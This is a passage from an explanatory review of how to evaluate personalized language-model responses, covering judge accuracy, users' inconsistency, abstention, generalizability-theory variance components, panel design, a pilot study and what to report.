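Kimi's 63.9% was the highest published result on under-personalized responses, though the public version of the paper omits some results for one of the five models tested. The models often detected a problem but misidentified it. Across the whole benchmark, they classified 26.6% of under-personalized responses as over-personalized. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so the main difficulty was deciding how the information should affect the response, not finding it.

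The students' low score for detecting too much personalization is harder to interpret. They missed nearly half of these errors, but they may have thought some of the responses were acceptable. Since the users are invented, nobody can ask them whether they would agree. Kimi scored higher partly because it flagged responses more readily, including a quarter of the correct ones.

When the model judges saw both responses side by side, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately, the correct one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. Compliance scores have the same disadvantage because a judge usually sees one response at a time.

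*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the results by their own standards. Of 51 volunteers, most of them technical users, 82% said they had done this. To automate it, Itzhak and colleagues have a model rewrite coding problems in the words of an invented user, such as a beginner. Model judges then compare two models' responses from that user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones.

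Six graduate students checked a sample of the verdicts. On the original problems, the kappa between students and model judges was 0.78. The sample included only eight rewritten problems, so the kappas for those are almost meaningless. On average, a student and a model judge both judged four of these problems, and a pair of students both judged fewer than two. The kappa was −0.06 between students and model judges, which is close to chance, and −0.17 between students.

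The students also found the work exhausting. They sometimes skimmed the longer responses and struggled to judge technical requests they wouldn't have made themselves. Itzhak and colleagues therefore call the results for rewritten problems inconclusive. The jump from 3% to 77% depends on verdicts that no one has yet confirmed. Even the 0.78 is probably too high for ordinary cases, because the sample included only problems on which at least two model judges had agreed.

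### How often users agree with themselves

A judge can't reliably predict a choice that the user wouldn't make again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested how consistently users choose by having ten participants repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Participants preferred the same response in 68% of the comparisons. They chose it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had originally called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

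People seem to be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a scale up to 5, then rated some pairs again after a long delay. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They repeated exact ratings about as often as people repeated choices between two responses, or more often, even though an exact rating is harder to repeat. The samples are small, and the two studies used different people and responses.

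*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses research on opinion surveys to explain why people contradict themselves. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from the considerations that come to mind, and those considerations are different the next time.

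When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random might also have changed some of these verdicts, because losing a few votes can tip a close majority. Consistent ratings can also measure the wrong thing. If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", their ratings will mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether the response was comforting.

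The users' 68% also limits how accurate any judge can appear. Suppose a user has a usual preference between two responses but picks the other one with probability *e* on any given day. Two choices match if both follow the usual preference or both depart from it, so the rate of self-agreement is

$$r = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If *r* is 0.68, *e* is 0.20, so even a judge that always picked the user's usual preference would match only 80% of the recorded choices.

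That calculation assumes that users are equally unsure about every pair. At the other extreme, they might always make the same choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would again agree with themselves 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of the time, but now even a perfect judge would match only 68% of their choices. Other patterns fall between these two, so in general

$$r \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

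The limit is therefore between 68% and 80% across all comparisons. It is between 74% and 85% for comparisons where the user called one response much better, which are the only ones the study used to test judges.

With a limit in this range, the trained reward model's 72.8% may be close to the best possible result. The untrained judge's 59.6% is well below the limit, so users' inconsistency can't explain all of its errors. If users are equally unsure about every pair, the trained model matches the user's usual preference about 83% of the time, and the untrained judge about 64%. Users' inconsistency thus makes the gap between the two judges look smaller than it is.

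These limits are rough. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of self-agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The study also counted a change to "about the same" as inconsistent, which makes users look less consistent than they would if they had to choose one response. But some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

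An evaluation that aims to measure satisfaction should ask some users to judge the same responses twice, to check how consistent they are. Without this check, the evaluator can't tell whether a judge with 70% accuracy is nearly perfect or quite poor.

### Letting the judge abstain

If a judge knows when it is guessing, an evaluator can use only the verdicts it is confident about. Dong and colleagues had models rate their certainty from 1 to 100 and treated 80 as the threshold for high confidence. These are GPT-4's results on OpinionQA, on PRISM and on a set of personal reactions to news articles:

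| Data | Accuracy overall | Confident verdicts | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 63% | 480 of 3,015 (16%) | 80% | 60% |
| PRISM | 73% | 120 of 991 (12%) | 90% | 70% |
| Reactions to news | 59% | 4 of 506 (1%) | 100% | 59% |

Accuracy rises a lot, but the judge gives no usable verdict on at least 84% of the cases. On the reactions to news, it abstains almost every time. The threshold only picks out the cases in which the judge was already more likely to be right, and doesn't make it any better at predicting what people want.

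The same confidence threshold can affect models very differently. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was confident about 97% of its verdicts and no more accurate on those than on the others, while Command R+ was confident about only two. An evaluator therefore has to choose a threshold for each judge using cases where the users' own answers are known, then test it on new cases.

The crowd workers' majority vote was also more accurate when they felt sure, with 71% of those 42 items right compared with 62% of the rest. GPT-4 was right on 79% of the 48 items where it was confident. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpasses people on high-certainty cases, but with so few items the difference could be due to chance. The workers and GPT-4 were also confident about different sets of items, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

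A judge's confidence may not reflect anything about the user. On PRISM, GPT-4 was still confident in 92 cases when given only the person's religion, and it was right in 81 of them. Many of its confident verdicts were probably on pairs where almost anyone would prefer the same response. Personalization matters least for those pairs, so keeping only confident verdicts could remove most of what an evaluation of personalization is meant to measure.

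Abstaining can also bias a comparison between models. Suppose 100 users each choose between a response from Model A and one from Model B. The judge is confident about 20 users with common tastes, 16 of whom prefer A, and abstains on the other 80, 32 of whom prefer A. B is slightly ahead, since only 48 of the 100 users prefer A. But an evaluator who counted only the confident verdicts would report that A wins 80% of the time, even if all those verdicts were correct.

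To avoid this, the evaluator can ask a random sample of the remaining users for their own judgments. If 16 out of 40 prefer A, the combined estimate is

$$0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.48$$

which is the right answer, with 40 first-person judgments instead of 100. The judge's confident verdicts need a similar check, because on OpinionQA one in five of them was wrong.

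## Choosing the number of prompts, rubrics and judges

An evaluator with a limited budget can spend it on more prompts, more rubric authors or more judges. The variance components show which of these would reduce error the most. In the invented evaluation with 100 prompts, one author and one judge, the generalizability coefficient was 0.70. Putting the same components into the error formula gives the coefficient for other designs:

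| Prompts | Authors | Judges | Rubrics to write | Readings per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 0.82 |

A reading is one judge applying one rubric to one response. In these designs, every author writes a rubric for every prompt and every judge applies all the rubrics.

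Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, because 0.0015 of the total error variance of 0.00172 comes from the author's and the judge's biases toward particular models. Adding a second author and a second judge halves that part to 0.00075, so this design has less error with 400 readings per model than the larger set of prompts has with 1,000.

With one author and one judge, the coefficient can never exceed

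$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{ma} + \sigma^2_{mj} + \sigma^2_{maj}} = \frac{0.0040}{0.0040 + 0.0005 + 0.0010 + 0} = 0.73$$

### The limit in real benchmarks

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this limit for evaluations that use one rubric for every prompt. The data are about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine language-model judges scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely.

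Without rubric authors as a facet, the limit for a single judge is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

where $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is the system-by-judge component.

| Questions | Limit with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Limit with all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
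| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selection | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The numbers of judges apply when there are 30 questions and each judge gives three verdicts on every response. The three judges outside the current six were a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a second copy of another judge, run through a different provider. Anand treats the result from the six as the main one, since nobody would choose the other three for a real panel. Even with the six, the 95% interval for MT-Bench runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

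A copy of the same model run through a second provider disagreed with the original only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models disagreed with each other, so the two copies don't count as two independent judges.

The limit also depends on what the evaluator is comparing. When Anand compared the 14 models instead of the 42 systems, the nine-judge limit for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404, because more than half the variance between systems came from the prompt configurations.

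If the target is close to the limit, the calculated number of prompts becomes unstable. In one analysis of MT-Bench, the limit was 0.804, and a single judge needed 860 questions to reach 0.8. In another, with slightly fewer questions, the limit was 0.798, so no number of questions would have reached 0.8. A target of 0.75 gives a more useful result in the second analysis, where two judges with 30 questions do as well as one judge with 77.

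### Changing how the judge scores

Both of those analyses used MT-Bench's own protocol instead of Anand's general rubric. Switching to this protocol, with the same systems, questions and judges, raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed for 0.8 from 18 to 3. (The match with the six-judge limit is a coincidence.) The protocol has different instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand changed all of these together, so we can't tell which one helped.

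Pairwise comparison raised the limit further, to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Four judges compared responses from 12 systems with GPT-4o mini's responses to the same 24 questions, and saw each pair in both orders. Anand concludes that the low limits come from scoring responses one at a time, not from using language models as judges.

That conclusion is uncertain because the pairwise test used fewer judges and systems, and some of the systems were from 2023. Without the 2023 systems, the limits were 0.954 and 0.974 for the two orders, but the lowest interval given for this restricted comparison starts at 0.824, which is below three of the six-judge limits for single responses.

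Pairwise judging also has a position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first. That is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published comparisons of win rates. The bias reached 25 points for one system, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. Evaluators should show every pair in both orders.

With individualized rubrics, a judge could compare two models' responses and decide which one meets each criterion better. This would show which model does better, but not how many of the user's criteria either one meets.

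### The smallest detectable difference

A coefficient doesn't show how large a lead has to be before an evaluator can trust it. For that, Anand uses the smallest difference between two models that would be statistically significant:

$$\text{smallest detectable difference} = 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}}$$

In the invented evaluation, the smallest significant difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.00172), or 0.115. With two authors and two judges it falls to 0.083, so a lead of 0.10 would be significant in the second design but not in the first. If the true difference were exactly 0.115, the first design would give a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be about 0.16.

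With one of the nine judges and 30 questions, Anand's smallest detectable differences range from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. For MT-Bench, the smallest detectable difference is 0.63 points, and using all 80 of its questions lowers it only to 0.54. That is still about half the 1.09-point gap between the highest and lowest average scores of the 42 systems. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. After conversion to the same scale, all were below 0.54 points, and their median was 0.17.

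Some of the 17 improvements may still be real. The calculation includes the weak and outdated judges, and MT-Bench's own protocol gives a somewhat lower figure. Many papers also compare two versions of the same model. A judge that favors one version's style will probably favor the other's too, so the error in the difference between their scores may be smaller than for unrelated systems.

Confidence intervals that reflect only variation between prompts leave out variation between judges and instructions, and they become less trustworthy as the evaluation grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena. When a single judge with one set of instructions scored 100 matches, the 95% intervals had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average result across all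 judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because more matches made the interval narrower but left it centered on that judge's own result.

### Why these numbers don't transfer directly

Anand used the same rubric for all prompts within each protocol, so none of these limits includes variation between rubric authors. Individualized rubrics add at least one more source of error that additional prompts may not reduce, which would lower the limit. But specific criteria could raise the limit by leaving judges less room to favor a model. Anand tried a checklist when selecting questions and found that it separated systems about a quarter as well as a single overall rating. However, that trial had only five systems and one judge, and the checklist was not a set of expert rubrics written for each prompt. Determining which effect is larger would require a study with several rubric authors.

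### More authors and judges at the same cost

An evaluator can reduce the tilts without adding readings by dividing the prompts among several authors and judges. Suppose two authors in the invented example each write half of the 100 rubrics, and two judges each apply half of each author's rubrics. The evaluation still needs 100 rubrics and 100 readings per model, but its coefficient rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The fully crossed design reaches 0.82 with four times as many readings. If five authors and five judges shared the work, the coefficient would be 0.88.

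In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for judges by rotating through a panel of five. They checked how often the top model differed from the one ranked first using the full panel's data. With five judge calls per MT-Bench question, it differed in 51% of samples with a single judge, 33% with randomly assigned judges and 20% with rotation. The rate was 27% when all five judges scored the same response, because that left no judge calls for other responses to the question.

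The comparison shows only how well rotation reproduces the panel's ranking, which may itself be wrong. The five judges on the panel were also the five models being tested. For rotation to work with rubrics, the same rubric author and judge must handle all models' responses to a given prompt. Otherwise, differences in strictness won't cancel out. The evaluator should also assign prompts at random, so that one judge doesn't get all the medical questions.

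Having a judge score the same response more than once is usually a poor use of the budget. For every budget Anand examined, the best design had each judge score a response once. Messing found that using three judges and three versions of their instructions on a safety benchmark would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more versions and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

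The best balance can differ with human raters. When Song and colleagues planned a writing test for students, adding a second human rater cut the prompts needed for each type of task from four to two. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which simulated comparisons between two models, found that using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results for the same total number of ratings. An evaluator therefore needs variance components from the actual task before choosing a design.

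### A pilot study

A pilot with ten models, 30 prompts, three authors and three judges would require 90 rubrics and 2,700 readings, plus some repeats. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect responses to shared prompts.** Every model answers all 30 prompts, which should come from the same source as those in the main evaluation. This separates differences between models from differences between prompts.
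2. **Collect second responses to ten of the prompts.** These separate a model's consistent strength on a prompt from luck in one response. They also allow a useful check: if the evaluator treats the two sets of responses as coming from different models, the true difference is zero. Anand made this check and found significant differences 2.5% of the time.
3. **Have every author write a rubric for every prompt.** The authors should work independently and without seeing the responses. Their rubrics identify the model-by-author component and separate the model-by-prompt component from the model-by-prompt-by-author component.
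4. **Have every judge apply every rubric.** This identifies the model-by-judge component and the judges' interactions with prompts and authors. The judges should come from different developers and should not be among the models being tested.
5. **Repeat the verdicts on a subset.** Without repeats, a judge's inconsistency is inseparable from the four-way interaction between model, prompt, author and judge.
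6. **Ask users about some responses to their own prompts.** They should apply their criteria and then say how satisfied they are, and some should do this again a few days later. Their answers show how far third-person verdicts depart from the user's, including any errors that all the judges share, and how well compliance predicts satisfaction.
7. **Compare possible designs.** The evaluator puts the components into the error formula and picks the cheapest design that can detect a difference large enough to matter.

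The pilot has three judges because two give only a rough estimate of the model-by-judge component. With ten models and two judges, an estimate of 0.0010 would have a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0033, even with unlimited prompts. A third judge narrows the interval to between 0.0006 and 0.0022. *PainterBench* (2026), which uses several raters for each drawing, deals with such uncertainty by checking that its planned number of raters would still reach the target reliability at the lower end of the interval.

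The pilot must use the same judge settings as the main evaluation. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, turning on the judge's reasoning changed the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of 400 patches.

Step 5 can fail because many services save a model's reply and return it when they receive the same request again. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Evaluators should turn this caching off and record each reply's identifier, since Anand found the problem through these identifiers. They should also count each judge's missing verdicts, because some reasoning models returned nothing when their output limit was too low.

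The users' verdicts from step 6 can also correct the judges' results. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does this with labels from 20 or 40 participants, using a method called prediction-powered estimation. Suppose the judges put Model A ahead by 0.04 over 500 prompts, but on the 40 prompts that users also judged, the judges' lead for A is 0.03 larger than the users' lead. Subtracting 0.03 gives a corrected lead of 0.01. But if the gap between judges and users has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts, the correction has a standard error of 0.024, so 40 prompts are too few to confirm such a small lead.

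### Fitting the model

The usual tool is a linear mixed model, which estimates all the variance components at once. Messing fits one with the `lmer` function in the programming language R, using restricted maximum likelihood (REML). This method finds the variances that best explain the scores after allowing for the average effects that the model also has to estimate. For the pilot, the formula could be:

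```
score ~ factor(reading) + (1|model)
  + (1|model:prompt) + (1|model:author) + (1|model:judge)
  + (1|model:prompt:author) + (1|model:prompt:judge)
  + (1|model:author:judge) + (1|model:prompt:author:judge)
```

Here `reading` identifies each combination of prompt, author and judge. Giving each combination its own average removes the seven effects that are the same for every model, such as a rubric's strictness. Each term in brackets estimates one component, and the variation between repeated verdicts estimates the remaining noise. If some models answered a prompt twice, the formula also needs a term for the individual response.

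When the design is complete and balanced, the evaluator can instead calculate the components directly from averages, as in the example with three models and three prompts. Anand chose this method because it is fast enough to repeat for many different panels. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) does the calculation for models, items and repeated trials, but has no separate facets for authors and judges.

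When direct calculation gives a negative variance, analysts usually replace it with zero. Anand does so only when reporting shares of variance and keeps the negative values when calculating error, since replacing them would overstate the error on average. For planning, zero is safer than a negative value, but the evaluator should also try the upper end of the component's interval, because two judges may agree about ten models by chance and a third may not.

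With few models, the variance between them is the least precise estimate. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for this variance was wider than the estimate itself, while the smallest detectable difference was accurate to about 7%. With four or five models, evaluators should plan around the detectable difference and give little weight to the coefficient. The Bayesian method in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives a range of plausible variances instead of a single best value, which makes the uncertainty harder to overlook.

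Compliance scores average over many verdicts, so a linear model is often adequate. It works less well when rubrics are very short or when most responses score close to 0 or 1. Evaluators can instead model each "met" or "not met" verdict with a logistic mixed model, adding terms for the criteria within each rubric. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends this family of models for benchmark results, though it notes that they require more assumptions. Because these models' components describe log-odds, the evaluator can't put them directly into the error formula for compliance scores. The evaluator has to simulate verdicts from the fitted model, apply the weights and penalties, and see how much the final scores vary.

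If users supply several prompts each, the model also needs model-by-user terms, and any interval based on resampling should draw whole users rather than single prompts. Qin and colleagues likewise resampled whole questions when each question had several rubrics. With one rubric per question, attacks succeeded against 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rubrics and 98% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. With three, the rates were 81.5% and 82.2%, and the intervals overlapped, so there was no good evidence that either model wrote better rubrics.

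### Choosing a model for one user

The calculation changes if the aim is to find the best model for one user. That user is then a fixed facet, and how well a model suits them in particular counts as quality instead of error. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, found that treating the eight rating scales in a school writing test as fixed raised its reliability from 0.89 to 0.95.

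The effect can be much larger with a single user. In the invented example with users, the variance between models is 0.0040, the model-by-user component is 0.0020, and the component for prompts within users is 0.0120. Suppose one user supplies 100 prompts. Leaving out authors and judges, the coefficient for conclusions about users in general is

$$\frac{0.0040}{0.0040 + 0.0020 + 0.00012} = 0.65$$

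For conclusions about this user alone, it is

$$\frac{0.0040 + 0.0020}{0.0040 + 0.0020 + 0.00012} = 0.98$$

Adding more of this user's own prompts would help with this decision, but adding more users would not. If the user also writes the criteria and judges the responses, authors and judges become fixed too, because nobody else's opinion would be an acceptable substitute. The remaining errors come from the choice of prompts, random variation in the responses, and the user's own inconsistency. If another person or a model writes the criteria or judges the responses, any bias they introduce still counts as error.

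In the simplest design, the user compares two models' responses to their own prompts, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. If the user truly prefers one model's response 65% of the time, about 85 prompts give an 80% chance of a significant result. That is a lot of work for one person. With these components, models' true scores for one user have a correlation of √(0.0040/0.0060), or 0.82, with their scores for users in general, so a general ranking would often be good enough to pick two or three candidates for the user to test. The exchange test could also show whether the candidates adapt to this user or are just good in general.

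### What to report

In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with a language-model judge, about a fifth stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, and fewer than half reported any uncertainty. A report on an evaluation with individualized rubrics should include:

- the models, prompts, users, rubric authors and judges that the conclusions are meant to cover
- how many of each the evaluation used, and which authors and judges handled which prompts
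- the judges' exact versions, instructions and settings, and whether caching was off
- the variance components with their intervals, including any negative estimates
- each difference between models, with an interval that allows for other authors and judges, and the smallest detectable difference
- how many users judged responses to their own prompts, and how closely the judges matched them
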